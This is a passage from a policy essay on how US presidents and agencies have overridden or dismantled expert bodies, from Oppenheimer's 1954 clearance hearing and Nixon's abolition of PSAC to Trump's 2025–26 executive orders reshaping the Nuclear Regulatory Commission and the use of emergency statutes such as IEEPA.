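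The security case had some substance. Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to Army security officers in 1943 about a friend who had approached him on behalf of the Soviet Union. Isidor Rabi, who had called the bomb "evil", succeeded him as chairman of the GAC and kept his own clearance, so opposing the weapon was not enough to end an adviser's career. But the AEC had known about most of Oppenheimer's past when it cleared him in 1947. Since then the country had become much more afraid of spies, and his advice had made him powerful enemies. The board's majority cited that advice in its written reasons, which is stronger evidence of motive than exists for most later cases.

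The procedure was also unfair. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed reports to Strauss, while the AEC's lawyer used classified files that the defence could not read. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision because the AEC had broken its own rules. She did not decide whether he should have had a clearance.

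### Nixon's science advisers

Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Its eighteen scientists and engineers served staggered four-year terms and met for two days a month. Primack and von Hippel (1974) explain in *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations* that the committee and the White House science staff were meant to counter the "sometimes self-serving recommendations" that agencies sent to the president.

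Under Richard Nixon, PSAC members and former members opposed two of the president's programmes. One was a government-funded supersonic airliner. In early 1969 Nixon asked a panel under Richard Garwin, a PSAC member who had designed the device for the Mike test, to review the project. Primack and von Hippel's *The Supersonic Transport* (1974) quotes the panel's recommendation to end the development contracts and withdraw government support. A separate committee of senior officials received equally discouraging reports. One of its panels expected that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic boom intolerable. In September Nixon announced that he would go ahead with the airliner because he wanted the country to keep its lead in air transport. The White House tried to keep both sets of findings confidential.

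Congressional committees invited Garwin to testify in 1970, after the president's science adviser had mentioned his report in public. Garwin said that the Federal Aviation Administration had relaxed its specifications each time Boeing, the manufacturer, failed to meet them, and that the aircraft would make as much airport noise as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. The Senate voted against funding the project that December, and Congress ended it a few months later. Garwin's report stayed secret until long after the debate.

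The other programme was Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Nixon requested money for it in 1969, and a series of former PSAC members, consultants and science advisers criticised it before Congress. One senator said he could not find any former presidential science adviser who supported it.

In the autumn of 1972, PSAC met to discuss how to improve its relations with the president and learned that it was being disbanded. Guyford Stever, who directed the National Science Foundation, arrived as the members were leaving. In *Tumult*, Stever (2002) recalled that Luis Alvarez, who had lobbied for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, blurted out, "We've been fired."

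Nixon made the wider changes public on 26 January 1973. His message to Congress, printed in the United States Code's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* (1973), proposed to abolish the White House Office of Science and Technology and transfer its work to Stever's foundation. He gave efficiency as the reason, saying that the president's staff should be smaller and that closing the science office along with a council on space would save more than $2 million a year. He said he would "continue to draw primarily" on the Defense Department for advice on military technology.

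There is good evidence that dissent contributed to Nixon's decision to abolish the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), although he did not say he was punishing it. Stever called the public challenges over missile defence and the supersonic airliner "an immediate reason", and remembered that the White House could not bear even to hear the committee's name. When he told two of Nixon's senior officials that the government still needed something like PSAC, they ruled it out.

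Stever also thought it "simplistic" to blame the missile dispute alone. Presidents had been losing interest in PSAC for a decade. Under President Kennedy, the National Security Council's growing staff took over much of the defence work on which the committee had built its reputation. Its newer subjects, such as food and pollution, rarely had clear answers. President Johnson's White House had lost confidence in its scientists during the Vietnam War. The timing fits reprisal only loosely, because Congress had cancelled the airliner more than a year before PSAC's last meeting. Nixon's 1973 plan also closed an emergency-planning office that had not defied him.

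Holdren, Jeanloz and von Hippel (2025), in *Remembering Richard Garwin*, connect the closure more directly to Garwin's testimony. They knew and admired him, and von Hippel had also co-written the 1974 account. Stever was closer to the events, though he gained new duties from the change. His explanation, that public dissent ended a committee already losing influence, fits the dates better.

### A committee that lapsed

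Federal advisory committees expire after two years unless renewed, so an agency can also end one by doing nothing. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, set up a committee on 25 June 2001 to review its science and technology. The fifteen members included James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, and the physicist Sidney Drell, an arms control specialist, because the agency's first head wanted a range of views, according to the Arms Control Association. The NNSA let the committee expire in June 2003, soon after Linton Brooks took over, and told the members in a short email, according to Physics Today's *Disbanding of NNSA Advisory Panel Raises Concerns* (2003).

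The suspicion of retaliation rests mainly on timing. That March, Drell and another member, Raymond Jeanloz, had published an article arguing that the United States should not develop new types of nuclear weapons. LA Weekly pointed out that the committee ended four months later. Drell told a newspaper that he presumed the agency "did not value us or found us a nuisance".

Officials gave several other reasons. According to Kucia's *NNSA Folds Advisory Council*, a spokesman said that the term had simply run out and that Brooks had "no shortage of advice" from a council of three officials, including Brooks himself. The Bush administration also said that the committee had finished its work, although, according to its charter, the agency expected to need it "on a continuing basis". In 2005 the House Armed Services Committee mentioned the administrative burden of supporting the advisory committee,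 in a passage reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *National Nuclear Security Administration Advisory Committee* (2005).

The evidence does not settle whether the committee was disbanded because of its advice. Drell and Jeanloz had criticised the weapons in their own article, so the committee itself may never have given the advice in question. Jeanloz said that the agency had carried out some of the committee's recommendations, and he could think of nothing in its final report that would embarrass the new leadership. The new agency head's lack of attachment to his predecessor's committee would explain the decision at least as well. But the burden of holding meetings does not explain why the agency then withheld the finished report, which Jeanloz said was entirely unclassified.

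### JASON

JASON is a group of scientists who have studied technical problems for the Pentagon and other agencies since around 1960. It had about forty members by the 1970s. Much of its work is classified. Unusually, existing members choose new ones, so an official who dislikes the group's conclusions cannot appoint more agreeable people.

In late 2001, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, insisted that JASON admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. JASON refused because it thought the three did not meet its standards. Physics Today reported that DARPA complained the group had too many physicists and cancelled its contract. Within months, JASON had a new contract with another Pentagon office, which planned research for the whole department.

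That office's successor dropped JASON in 2019. Aftergood (2019), in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*, reported that the Pentagon's contract paid for running JASON and allowed any government agency to order a study under it. The Pentagon had been seeking bids for another five-year contract, but on 28 March, with the old one about to expire, it cancelled the competition. It offered instead to pay for a single study, which other agencies could not have added to.

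A Pentagon spokeswoman told Defense News (2019) that the department's needs had changed and that buying one study made "the most economic sense". Nobody has identified a JASON report that provoked the decision. An official familiar with the contract told Aftergood, "I do not know the reason". A former intelligence official told Defense News that people were looking for a "nefarious intent" that did not exist, and that the only JASON study the official had seen "didn't really represent reality". Aftergood suspected a wider effort to limit independent advice because the Navy had recently closed its own research advisory committee. That is possible, but an agency may also stop buying studies because it doesn't find them useful.

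The NNSA, which had let its own committee lapse sixteen years earlier, had JASON studies under way and gave the group an eight-month, $5 million contract (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies*, 2019). Twenty-eight members of Congress, mostly Democrats, demanded an explanation from the Pentagon. In December Congress directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON (Federation of American Scientists, 2019) and expected a different under secretary to manage it. The Pentagon then requested no money for JASON in the next budget, so the House added $3 million (Federation of American Scientists, 2020).

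### The dismissals of 2025

The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major computer intrusions for the Department of Homeland Security. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and its members included officials and private experts. Late in 2024 it began investigating Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government that had broken into nine American telecommunications companies. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the department's acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended the membership of everyone on the department's advisory committees, including this board.

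According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025), Huffman's memo gave two reasons, "eliminating the misuse of resources" and ensuring that the department's work would "prioritize our national security". The second reason fits this board poorly, because the board was investigating a foreign government's access to American phone networks.

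In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who had worked with two of the department's committees, called the dismissals purely political and predicted that new committees would tell Trump what he wanted to hear. He said the department had not run its committees this way before. But Huffman dismissed the members of every committee at once, which suggests that he was not aiming at the Salt Typhoon inquiry. The board had not yet reported on that inquiry, so it had given no advice on it to punish. Gizmodo also reported that the department told former members they were "welcome to reapply". The order still left the inquiry without its investigators.

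The motive is much clearer in the case of Chris Krebs, a former member of the review board. He had led the government's cybersecurity agency until Trump fired him in November 2020 for publicly defending the security of that year's election. He resigned from the board two days before Huffman's memo. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to revoke any clearance Krebs held and to investigate his time in government, accusing him in the order of falsely denying that the election had been rigged. Trump thus gave an official's unwelcome professional judgement as a reason for withdrawing a clearance, which the AEC's commissioners had avoided doing in 1954.

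### What protected the survivors

JASON survived two contract cancellations because each time another government office wanted its work, and the office that had cancelled the contract could not stop that office from signing a new one. By contrast, PSAC advised only the president, and the NNSA's committee advised only the NNSA.

Support in Congress helped most when it came from people who controlled money. Representative Jim Cooper chaired the subcommittee that oversaw the NNSA, and he made the JASON cancellation public in April 2019 when he questioned the agency's head at a hearing. Representative Edward Markey had protested just as strongly in 2003, but his party was in the minority and he could only write letters. Two years later the House Armed Services Committee "encouraged" the NNSA to consider bringing back its advisory committee. The agency eventually had an advisory committee on weapons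 again and widened its remit in 2023. In 1973 Congress had 60 days to respond to Nixon's plan and did nothing, which nearly shocked Stever. A congressman told him that the president could presumably organise the White House however he wanted.

A statute makes an advisory body harder to abolish but does not guarantee it a budget. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to get its own technical advice. The office opened in late 1973, the year Nixon closed his own science office. Six senators and six representatives served as its board of directors. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, they stopped funding the office without repealing the law that had created it, and it closed in 1995.

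That closure shows that legislators also give up expert advice, but it was not an executive override. The legislators whom the office advised ended it themselves. They did not need a security claim, and they had to cut its funding through the public budget process.

Advisers have often outlasted their committees, partly because they did not depend on the government for a living. IBM employed Garwin for most of his career, let him spend up to a third of his time advising the government, and asked him not to tell the company what he was working on. He lost another post when the George W. Bush administration dismissed a State Department board that he chaired, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Arms Control Panel Dismissed*, but he was still helping the White House under Obama. Jeanloz chaired the National Academies' committee on arms control from 2005 to 2025. After losing his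 clearance, Oppenheimer kept his job as director of an institute in Princeton but could no longer advise on secret weapons. For an expert with a secure income, losing a clearance is therefore a more serious threat than losing a committee seat.

### Advisers whom a president can trust

Nixon's defenders can reply that nobody can speak freely to an adviser who may testify against them a few months later. A president who expects such testimony will ask advisers fewer questions, show them fewer documents, and so make decisions with worse information. If so, a president may need to dismiss disloyal advisers to keep getting honest advice.

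Lee DuBridge had opposed the hydrogen bomb on the GAC before becoming Nixon's first science adviser. He behaved as this argument requires, giving his honest opinion in private and not embarrassing the president. In March 1969 he privately advised against continuing with the airliner. A year later he told a senator that Nixon had taken a broader view and reached a sound decision. When a congressman pressed him, he said, "I am a soldier." The public therefore heard a scientist endorse a project he had recently thought unwise. Nixon still replaced him that September.

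Garwin compared himself to "a lawyer who has many clients", who may serve one as long as he does not use what he has learned from another. He argued that so few people understood these programmes that Congress needed his help as well, and he always said that he was speaking for himself. But a lawyer would not normally argue against one client on behalf of another in the same dispute. Nixon had reason to feel that Garwin had changed sides, even if Garwin revealed no secrets.

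This could justify replacing Garwin, whose term was ending anyway, but hardly justifies abolishing the whole committee. Turning to the Defense Department for advice on weapons didn't solve Nixon's problem either, because the department wanted to build them. Eisenhower evidently trusted science advisers who told him no. Stever thought they had arguably been the most successful of all, and credited the White House scientists of that period with stopping some "truly bad ideas" in military technology.

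The argument that presidents need advisers they trust applies to personal advisers, but several of the bodies that officials closed did a different job. The Cyber Safety Review Board, for example, investigated intrusions and published its findings. Its members did not need the president's confidence to examine how hackers had entered a phone network.

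## The remaking of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2025

Nixon could close his science committee because no decision required its consent. The NRC has stronger legal protection, since no company may run a commercial power reactor without its licence. Congress has not repealed that requirement, and the commissioners still vote on licences and rules. Since February 2025, however, President Trump has changed the commission's membership, taken control of its rulemaking and removed some reactors from its jurisdiction. The NRC is therefore a good test of whether the legal power to decide protects an expert body better than a right to advise.

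### White House review of draft rules

Until 2025 the NRC could issue major rules without showing them to the president first. The White House's *Executive Order 14215* (2025), which Trump signed on 18 February, requires independent agencies to send every significant rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's staff, before publishing it. The NRC told Camacho that the president decides if the commission and OIRA cannot agree. OIRA has reviewed even routine measures, such as certificates for casks that store spent fuel and the annual rule on licence fees.

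The order also lets the president's budget director stop an independent agency from spending money on particular activities, where the law permits. It makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on every employee of the executive branch. An NRC lawyer who thinks a statute requires a safety review can no longer take that position officially if either of them disagrees.

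The review process makes it harder for voters to see who decided what, although Trump justified these changes by accountability to voters. Draft rules now become public only after OIRA and the NRC have settled their differences. Steve Burns, who chaired the NRC under Obama, said this had "led to less transparency". A person familiar with the discussions told Camacho that OIRA wanted "no daylight between the White House and the NRC". If a safety requirement disappears from a draft at this stage, outsiders cannot tell whether the commissioners or the White House removed it.

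### Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025 Trump signed four orders on nuclear power. Executive Order 14300, the White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), was the one aimed directly at the commission. It gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and a year to decide whether an existing reactor may keep running. The deadlines are paused only if the applicant is at fault. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping those fees, so the agency loses money when a review runs late.

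The commission can still refuse a licence at the deadline, but engineers who have doubts in the seventeenth month must either refuse it or grant it with questions unanswered. Trump left little doubt that he considered excessive caution the worse mistake. In the order he accused the NRC of a "fundamental error" in trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" instead of "efficiently promoting safe, abundant nuclear energy". Congress had taken the job of promoting nuclear energy away from the regulator in 1974. The order's operative wording is more careful. The NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", and officials must carry out the order consistently with the law.

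Trump also ruled on a scientific question. The NRC bases its radiation rules on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose does harm in proportion to its size. In the order, Trump described such models as lacking a "sound scientific basis" and directed the NRC to reconsider them. The commissioners were formally free to keep the model, but they already knew the president's view of it.

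The order also gave the NRC 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. The agency was to work with the White House budget office and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk once led. The order required the agency to cut staff but allowed it to add people to license new reactors.

### Reactors that need no NRC licence

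Another of the May orders removed a class of reactors from the commission's jurisdiction. By law the NRC licenses certain Energy Department reactors built to show that a design is suitable for commercial use. In the White House's *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), Trump declared that advanced reactors under the department's control would be for research if they did not produce commercial electricity. On that reading, they need only the department's approval. He told the Energy Secretary to approve at least three of them outside the national laboratories, aiming to start a chain reaction in each by 4 July 2026. According to Nuclear News' *NRC confronts “unprecedented position”* (2025), the department told applicants that these reactors would not require NRC licensing and that their designs "can and will be fast-tracked" if the companies later sought an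 NRC license.

A start-up that builds a test reactor usually hopes to sell copies of it, so one could reasonably call the test a commercial demonstration. Trump found in advance that no test reactor in this class counts as one, which lets companies bypass the NRC for these tests. A company that wants to sell power to the grid still has to go to the NRC.

That limit is less clear in a third order, the White House's *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025). Trump directed the Army to start running a reactor at a domestic base by 30 September 2028 and to regulate it itself. This part has a clear legal basis, since the licensing law already exempts military work. But he also told the Energy Secretary to authorise privately funded reactors on the department's sites to power AI data centres, the first of them within 30 months. The secretary was to begin designating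 such data centres as critical defence facilities. A private reactor supplying a private data centre looks much more like ordinary commerce than a reactor on an Army base does, even if both stand on federal land.

### Hanson, Caputo and the majority

On Friday 13 June 2025, the White House emailed Commissioner Christopher Hanson to tell him that his position was terminated. He saw the message on Monday morning. Trump had first nominated him in 2020. Camacho reports that Hanson had since spoken out against cuts to the federal workforce. Hanson called the dismissal illegal but did not challenge it, according to Morgan Lewis' *With a New Chair and Full Commission, NRC Enters 2026* (2026). Gwynne Wilcox of the National Labor Relations Board and Rebecca Slaughter of the Federal Trade Commission did sue over their dismissals, so the courts considered the protections against removal at those agencies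 but not at the NRC.

Chairman David Wright's term ran out on 30 June, which left three commissioners and no chair. The three said in a joint statement the next day that they were "aligned" and that the orders and Congress had set "a bold new path". One of them, the Republican Annie Caputo, announced four weeks later that she would resign.

Caputo had long wanted the NRC to relax standards she thought excessive, so she probably did not object to the general direction of policy. In her email, she gave family reasons for leaving. Three people told Camacho that at a White House meeting that summer, Sergio Gor, the head of presidential personnel, made it clear to Caputo that the Energy Secretary was in charge. Two people said she resented being passed over as chair and was leaving either in protest or before Trump could fire her. These accounts are anonymous and allow for several motives, but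 if they are right, even a commissioner who agreed with the president on deregulation thought his staff had gone too far.

From her departure on 1 August until December, the commission had three members, the minimum for a legal quorum. One more departure would have left it unable to issue licences. Unlike an advisory body, the commission had to approve the licences Trump wanted, which may be one reason he left the two remaining Democrats in place.

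The Senate confirmed two new Republicans, Ho Nieh and Doug Weaver, who took their seats in December 2025, and Trump made Nieh chairman in January 2026. Nieh's term ends in June 2029, when Hanson's would have ended. If Hanson had kept his seat, Democrats would have held three of the five seats until at least June 2027, when Bradley Crowell's term expires. The dismissal therefore gave Republicans a majority about eighteen months early. It is less clear whether that changed any vote, because commissioners of both parties readily said they were aligned with the orders.

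### Energy Department staff at the NRC

Trump chose Adam Blake, who had founded a solar energy company, to run DOGE's work at the agency. Two Energy Department officials told Camacho that Blake has not told commissioners how to vote on specific items. Five federal officials said one of his main tasks is to carry out the Energy Secretary's vision for nuclear policy.

A steering committee also proposes regulatory changes, and the commissioners face pressure to act on them. According to two people familiar with the agency, its members are the NRC's top career manager, Mike King, its general counsel, David Taggart, and Seth Cohen, a senior legal adviser at the Energy Department. Taggart came to the NRC directly from the Energy Department, where he was acting general counsel. Three current officials told Camacho that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department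 or the White House. If they are right, the NRC now has something like a binding board above it, although no statute gives the department a veto.

The best-known dispute about this influence began at a meeting in early June 2025. David Wright, then chairman, later told a Senate committee that Cohen had said the NRC would "sort of rubber-stamp" designs that the Energy and Defense Departments had approved. He testified that he replied, "We don't rubber-stamp anything at the NRC." Another person familiar with the meeting said that Wright had misdescribed it and that Cohen had only suggested that NRC staff join the department's reviews so both agencies could work at the same time.

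The order's wording is closer to Wright's version. It tells the NRC to consider only risks that arise from a new use of such a design, and not to revisit risks that the other departments have "already" addressed. The NRC has since written a milder form of this into its regulations. Under a final rule announced on 22 October 2026, a company seeking a commercial licence may cite an earlier authorisation by the Energy Department or the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department. The company must identify how that authorisation satisfies each relevant NRC requirement and explain any change in the design, the site or the hazards. After receiving 136 comments, the agency clarified that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

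As written, the rule does not make NRC approval automatic. Burns had earlier welcomed staff guidance under which NRC engineers observe the other departments' reviews and ask questions, but he said the real test would be how the NRC handles a design those departments have already approved. A commission short of staff and facing an 18-month deadline has good reason to accept another agency's analysis without checking it. That test is still to come, because the rule was not due to take effect until around the end of November.

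### How much rested on national security

Trump gave different reasons for different steps, and only one of the orders depends mainly on a security claim.

| Step | Main reason given | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14215, February 2025 | The president's control of the executive branch | White House clears significant rules |
| Order 14300, May 2025 | Slow licensing and the need for more energy | Deadlines, staff cuts and rewritten regulations |
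| Order 14301, May 2025 | A reading of the licensing law | Test reactors move to the Energy Department |
| Order 14299, May 2025 | National security | The Army and the Energy Department approve reactors on their own sites |
| Hanson's dismissal, June 2025 | None in the email | An earlier Republican majority |

The February order begins with the constitutional argument that the Supreme Court later accepted in *Slaughter*, and does not mention national security. Order 14300 opens by calling abundant energy "a vital national- and economic-security interest" and directs the NRC to weigh security benefits when it licenses reactors. But its argument is about cost, delay and dependence on foreign suppliers, which anyone can dispute using public data. The order on test reactors refers to the national energy emergency that Trump declared in January 2025, although his reading of the statute does not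 depend on an emergency.

Security arguments did little to bring the commission under presidential control. They mattered more in moving reactors out of its jurisdiction, because the claim that a data centre is a defence facility can turn a commercial project into a government one. Someone designing a board to withstand security claims could easily overlook the risk of presidential control, because a president may be able to achieve it through ordinary powers over appointments, budgets and rules.

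### Staff and regulations

By February 2026 the NRC had lost more than 10 per cent of its staff in a year, according to Camacho. About a third of those who left took government-wide buyouts, and the rest resigned or lost their jobs. Morgan Lewis counted ten vacant office director posts in January, including the top post in the office that regulates reactors. The losses could make it harder to deliver the faster reviews that were promised.

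In February the NRC (2026) announced that it would reorganise into three lines of business, for new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste. Each line combines licensing with inspection under a "single point of accountability". This may help inspectors understand a plant from the start, but a manager with a licensing deadline will now also be accountable for what the inspectors find. The agency completed the change by mid-September.

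The rewriting of the regulations has been slower than Trump asked. By May 2026, twelve months into the eighteen, the NRC (2026) had finalised 5 of 27 planned rules and published 7 more for comment. The biggest proposals came later:

- On 1 July the NRC issued a 553-page proposal to rewrite the rules on how companies site, license, build, run and eventually decommission reactors, as described by Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.
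- On 15 July it published a proposal to replace its main principle of radiation protection.
- On 11 September it announced a broad overhaul of licensing and oversight, which appears to cover much of the same ground as the 1 July proposal. It would cut requirements that the agency considers outdated and give both existing plants and new applicants more flexibility, according to Newsroom America.

The radiation proposal has drawn the most attention. For 50 years, plants and hospitals have had to stay under the legal dose limits and also keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The NRC wants to replace ALARA with a list of protective steps that become stricter as doses approach the limit. Nieh told reporters that the agency was not lowering its standards. "We're just removing the ambiguity," he said in ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026). The limit for the general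 public stays at 100 millirem a year, about ten times the dose from a chest X-ray. The industry's trade association expects plants to keep doses far below the limits anyway, because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive.

Nieh's assurance is accurate about the general limits but incomplete. Workers could average their doses over several years, and plants could in some circumstances ask for a higher public limit in controlled areas. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed to a change in the standards for radioactive emissions that could also raise permissible doses. The Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, had already dropped ALARA in its own work that January. Its secretary signed a memo saying this would "advance those discussions" with the NRC about relaxing the commission's standards.

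### The reactor safeguards committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) advises the NRC, which makes the decisions. Congress established the committee in the Atomic Energy Act and required it to review certain applications, including those for construction permits and operating licences. Over the decades, NRC regulations gave it further work. In Order 14300, Trump told the NRC to reduce the committee's "personnel and functions" to the minimum required by statute and to focus its reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues.

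The ACRS began to comply with Executive Order 14300 before any rule changed. In July 2026 it recorded that it had chosen which technical documents to review "in accordance with the direction contained in" the order (ACRS, 2026). On 17 November the NRC published a rule formalising the cuts. According to *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that welcomes the change, the committee will no longer automatically review licence renewals, of which 85 are coming up. It will also need the commission's approval to start its own general studies, which it did not need before. The NRC expects to save 87.5 hours of review per renewal.

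Under the fast procedure the NRC used, the rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives "significant adverse comments" by 17 December, in which case it falls back on an identical proposal (Bureaucracy Times, *Federal Register Watch*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the rule, calling it "reflective of our mission" (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). There is a reasonable case for it, since an old plant with a good record may not need a second panel of experts to repeat the staff's work. The loss of self-initiated studies is harder to defend, because a committee that can study only what the commission assigns is unlikely to discover a hazard the commission has missed.

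Only Congress can authorize going below the statutory minimum. In July 2026, Democrats warned about a bill that would limit the committee's independent reviews of new reactors (Patteson, 2026, *Democrats sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of new nuclear reactors*).

The commission and its committee fared more alike than their different legal powers would suggest. Each kept what Congress had specified in statute, such as the licence requirement and the mandatory reviews, and lost much of what had rested on custom or the NRC's own regulations. That fits Datla and Revesz's argument that independence consists of particular prohibitions. The commission's power to decide still made a difference, because Trump had to keep a quorum, win Senate votes for new commissioners and let the NRC go through public rulemaking. He could not get a commercial licence simply by ordering one. But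 these steps mostly just delayed him, and he had new leadership and new rules under way within a year.

### The case for the changes

Supporters of the changes first point to the decline in reactor construction. Between 1954 and 1978, the government authorised 133 civilian reactors that companies went on to complete. Since 1978, by the White House's count in *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, only two have started construction and entered commercial service. The administration blames the commission for charging by the hour and treating every remote risk as a reason for delay.

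The figures don't explain why the country nearly stopped building reactors. Safety advocates told Camacho that cheap natural gas and a lack of financing mattered more than the NRC, which can only approve plants that companies apply to build. The NRC finished a new licensing framework for advanced reactors in March 2026, nearly two years before Congress's deadline, but by November it had received no applications under it, according to Gayed. Eight months is a short time to prepare an application, but a faster process evidently does not attract applicants at once.

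A stronger part of the defence is that Congress wanted much of this too. In the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024, it told the NRC to regulate in a way that is "efficient and does not unnecessarily limit" the civilian use of nuclear energy. Trump quoted those words in his order. To that extent he was pressing an agency to follow a statute, which even Peter Strauss's theory of the president as overseer allows. But the Act does not explain Hanson's dismissal or why Energy Department staff were on a steering committee.

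Nieh argued more broadly at an energy conference in June 2026 that "independence does not mean isolation" and that the NRC should not cut itself off from "the needs and interests of the country" (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). Few people would disagree with that principle, but it does not address the objection of the NRC's critics. They object that officials whose job is to promote reactors now take part in the agency's decisions, not that the agency considers the demand for electricity.

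In the year after the order, the NRC issued its first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, to TerraPower in Wyoming. It also renewed the licences of 18 existing reactors and completed one renewal in under 12 months, its fastest ever. August (2026) reported in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* that the NRC approved construction of a four-reactor plant in Texas on 9 November 2026, within its 18-month schedule.

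It is unclear how much of this the order caused. Nieh called the order "the catalyst", but Judi Greenwald of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that wants more reactors, told Camacho that the NRC had been getting faster before Trump returned. Even with its permit, the Texas plant needs another licence before it can operate, and Dow, the chemical company whose site it would stand on, has not yet decided to build it.

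### Safety

Nobody can yet say whether the changes have made nuclear power less safe. Serious accidents are so rare that several years without one would prove little, and the newly approved reactors are not running. Many of the rules are still proposals or have only just taken effect.

Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, both Democrats, support faster licensing but doubt that the NRC has assessed the combined effect of changing 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents at once. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released on 18 September, they asked for ten years of data on workers' radiation doses, to serve as a baseline, and for every formal objection that NRC staff had filed against the changes. They also asked what results would lead the agency to restore a requirement it had dropped.

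Inspection records would normally give the earliest warning, since inspectors find worn pumps and poor training long before they cause an accident. But the NRC has also changed its oversight programme to match the amount of inspection to how well it thinks the industry performs. If inspectors now report fewer faults, plants may have become safer, or inspectors may only be looking less often. Telling which is true would require comparing plants inspected under the old and new programmes, or sending a separate team to check a sample of plants.

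The staff's formal objections may be more revealing in the short run. If engineers warned that a change would weaken protection and managers overruled them without a technical answer, that would be evidence of harm even before an accident. From January 2027, Democrats will chair the committees that oversee the NRC and will be better able to demand those files.

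## Emergency and defence laws that go round a regulator

Trump brought the NRC under closer control mostly through appointments, budgets and rules, but he removed the Army's reactors from its authority through an exception that Congress had written into nuclear law. Several other statutes let a president or cabinet secretary bypass a regulator in a similar way. Truman claimed no statutory authority when he seized the steel mills in 1952. How far these statutes let officials override an expert judgement depends on what the officials must find before using them and who can check that finding.

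### National emergencies

A president who declares an emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 gains access to more than a hundred powers in other laws, and must name the ones the government will use. The Act itself gives the president no power over a regulator. It does not define an emergency. A declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a notice. The emergency that President Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force 46 years later.

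The National Emergencies Act at first allowed Congress to end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. After the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes in 1983, Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which a president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed both resolutions and Congress lacked the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023 with a resolution that President Joe Biden signed. In February 2025 the Senate voted down a resolution to end Trump's energy emergency.

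Even a successful vote would affect only the law on foreign transactions, because none of the other laws described below depends on a declaration under the 1976 Act. Officials can use those laws when there is no national emergency.

### Foreign transactions and the tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president block or regulate dealings in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, including imports and exports. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. Presidents have used the Act mainly for sanctions, but also to keep export controls running for most of the years between 1994 and 2018, when the main export statute had lapsed. The government has since used export controls to restrict AI models, as in the order of June 2026.

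In 2025 Trump became the first president to impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Under one ordinary procedure for imposing tariffs, the International Trade Commission, a bipartisan expert agency, must first find that imports are seriously injuring an American industry. IEEPA requires no such finding, so Trump could set tariffs on nearly every trading partner without waiting for the commission.

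The Supreme Court ended this use of the Act on 20 February 2026, when it held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss's summary, *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the Court distinguished the power to "regulate" imports, which the Act gives to the president, from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. The justices therefore decided the case on what the statute allows and did not have to rule on whether a trade deficit is really an emergency.

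The government had collected more than $130 billion under the tariffs by then. Within hours of the ruling, Trump imposed replacements under Section 122 of the Trade Act, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Section 122 does not require a finding by the trade commission either. But unlike the law he had used before, which had almost no limits, it caps tariffs at 15 per cent and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

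A later president could try the same method on a different regulator. The Cato Institute's *IEEPA tariffs and Supreme Court* describes a hypothetical president who wants to cut carbon emissions without new rules from the Environmental Protection Agency. She declares that fossil fuels strengthen foreign adversaries and bans imports of petrol cars. Cato argues that a ruling for Trump would have left no serious legal obstacle to this. The example is a good warning to Trump's supporters, but the ruling may not block it, because she bans imports rather than taxing them, and IEEPA expressly mentions prohibiting imports.

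### Defence production

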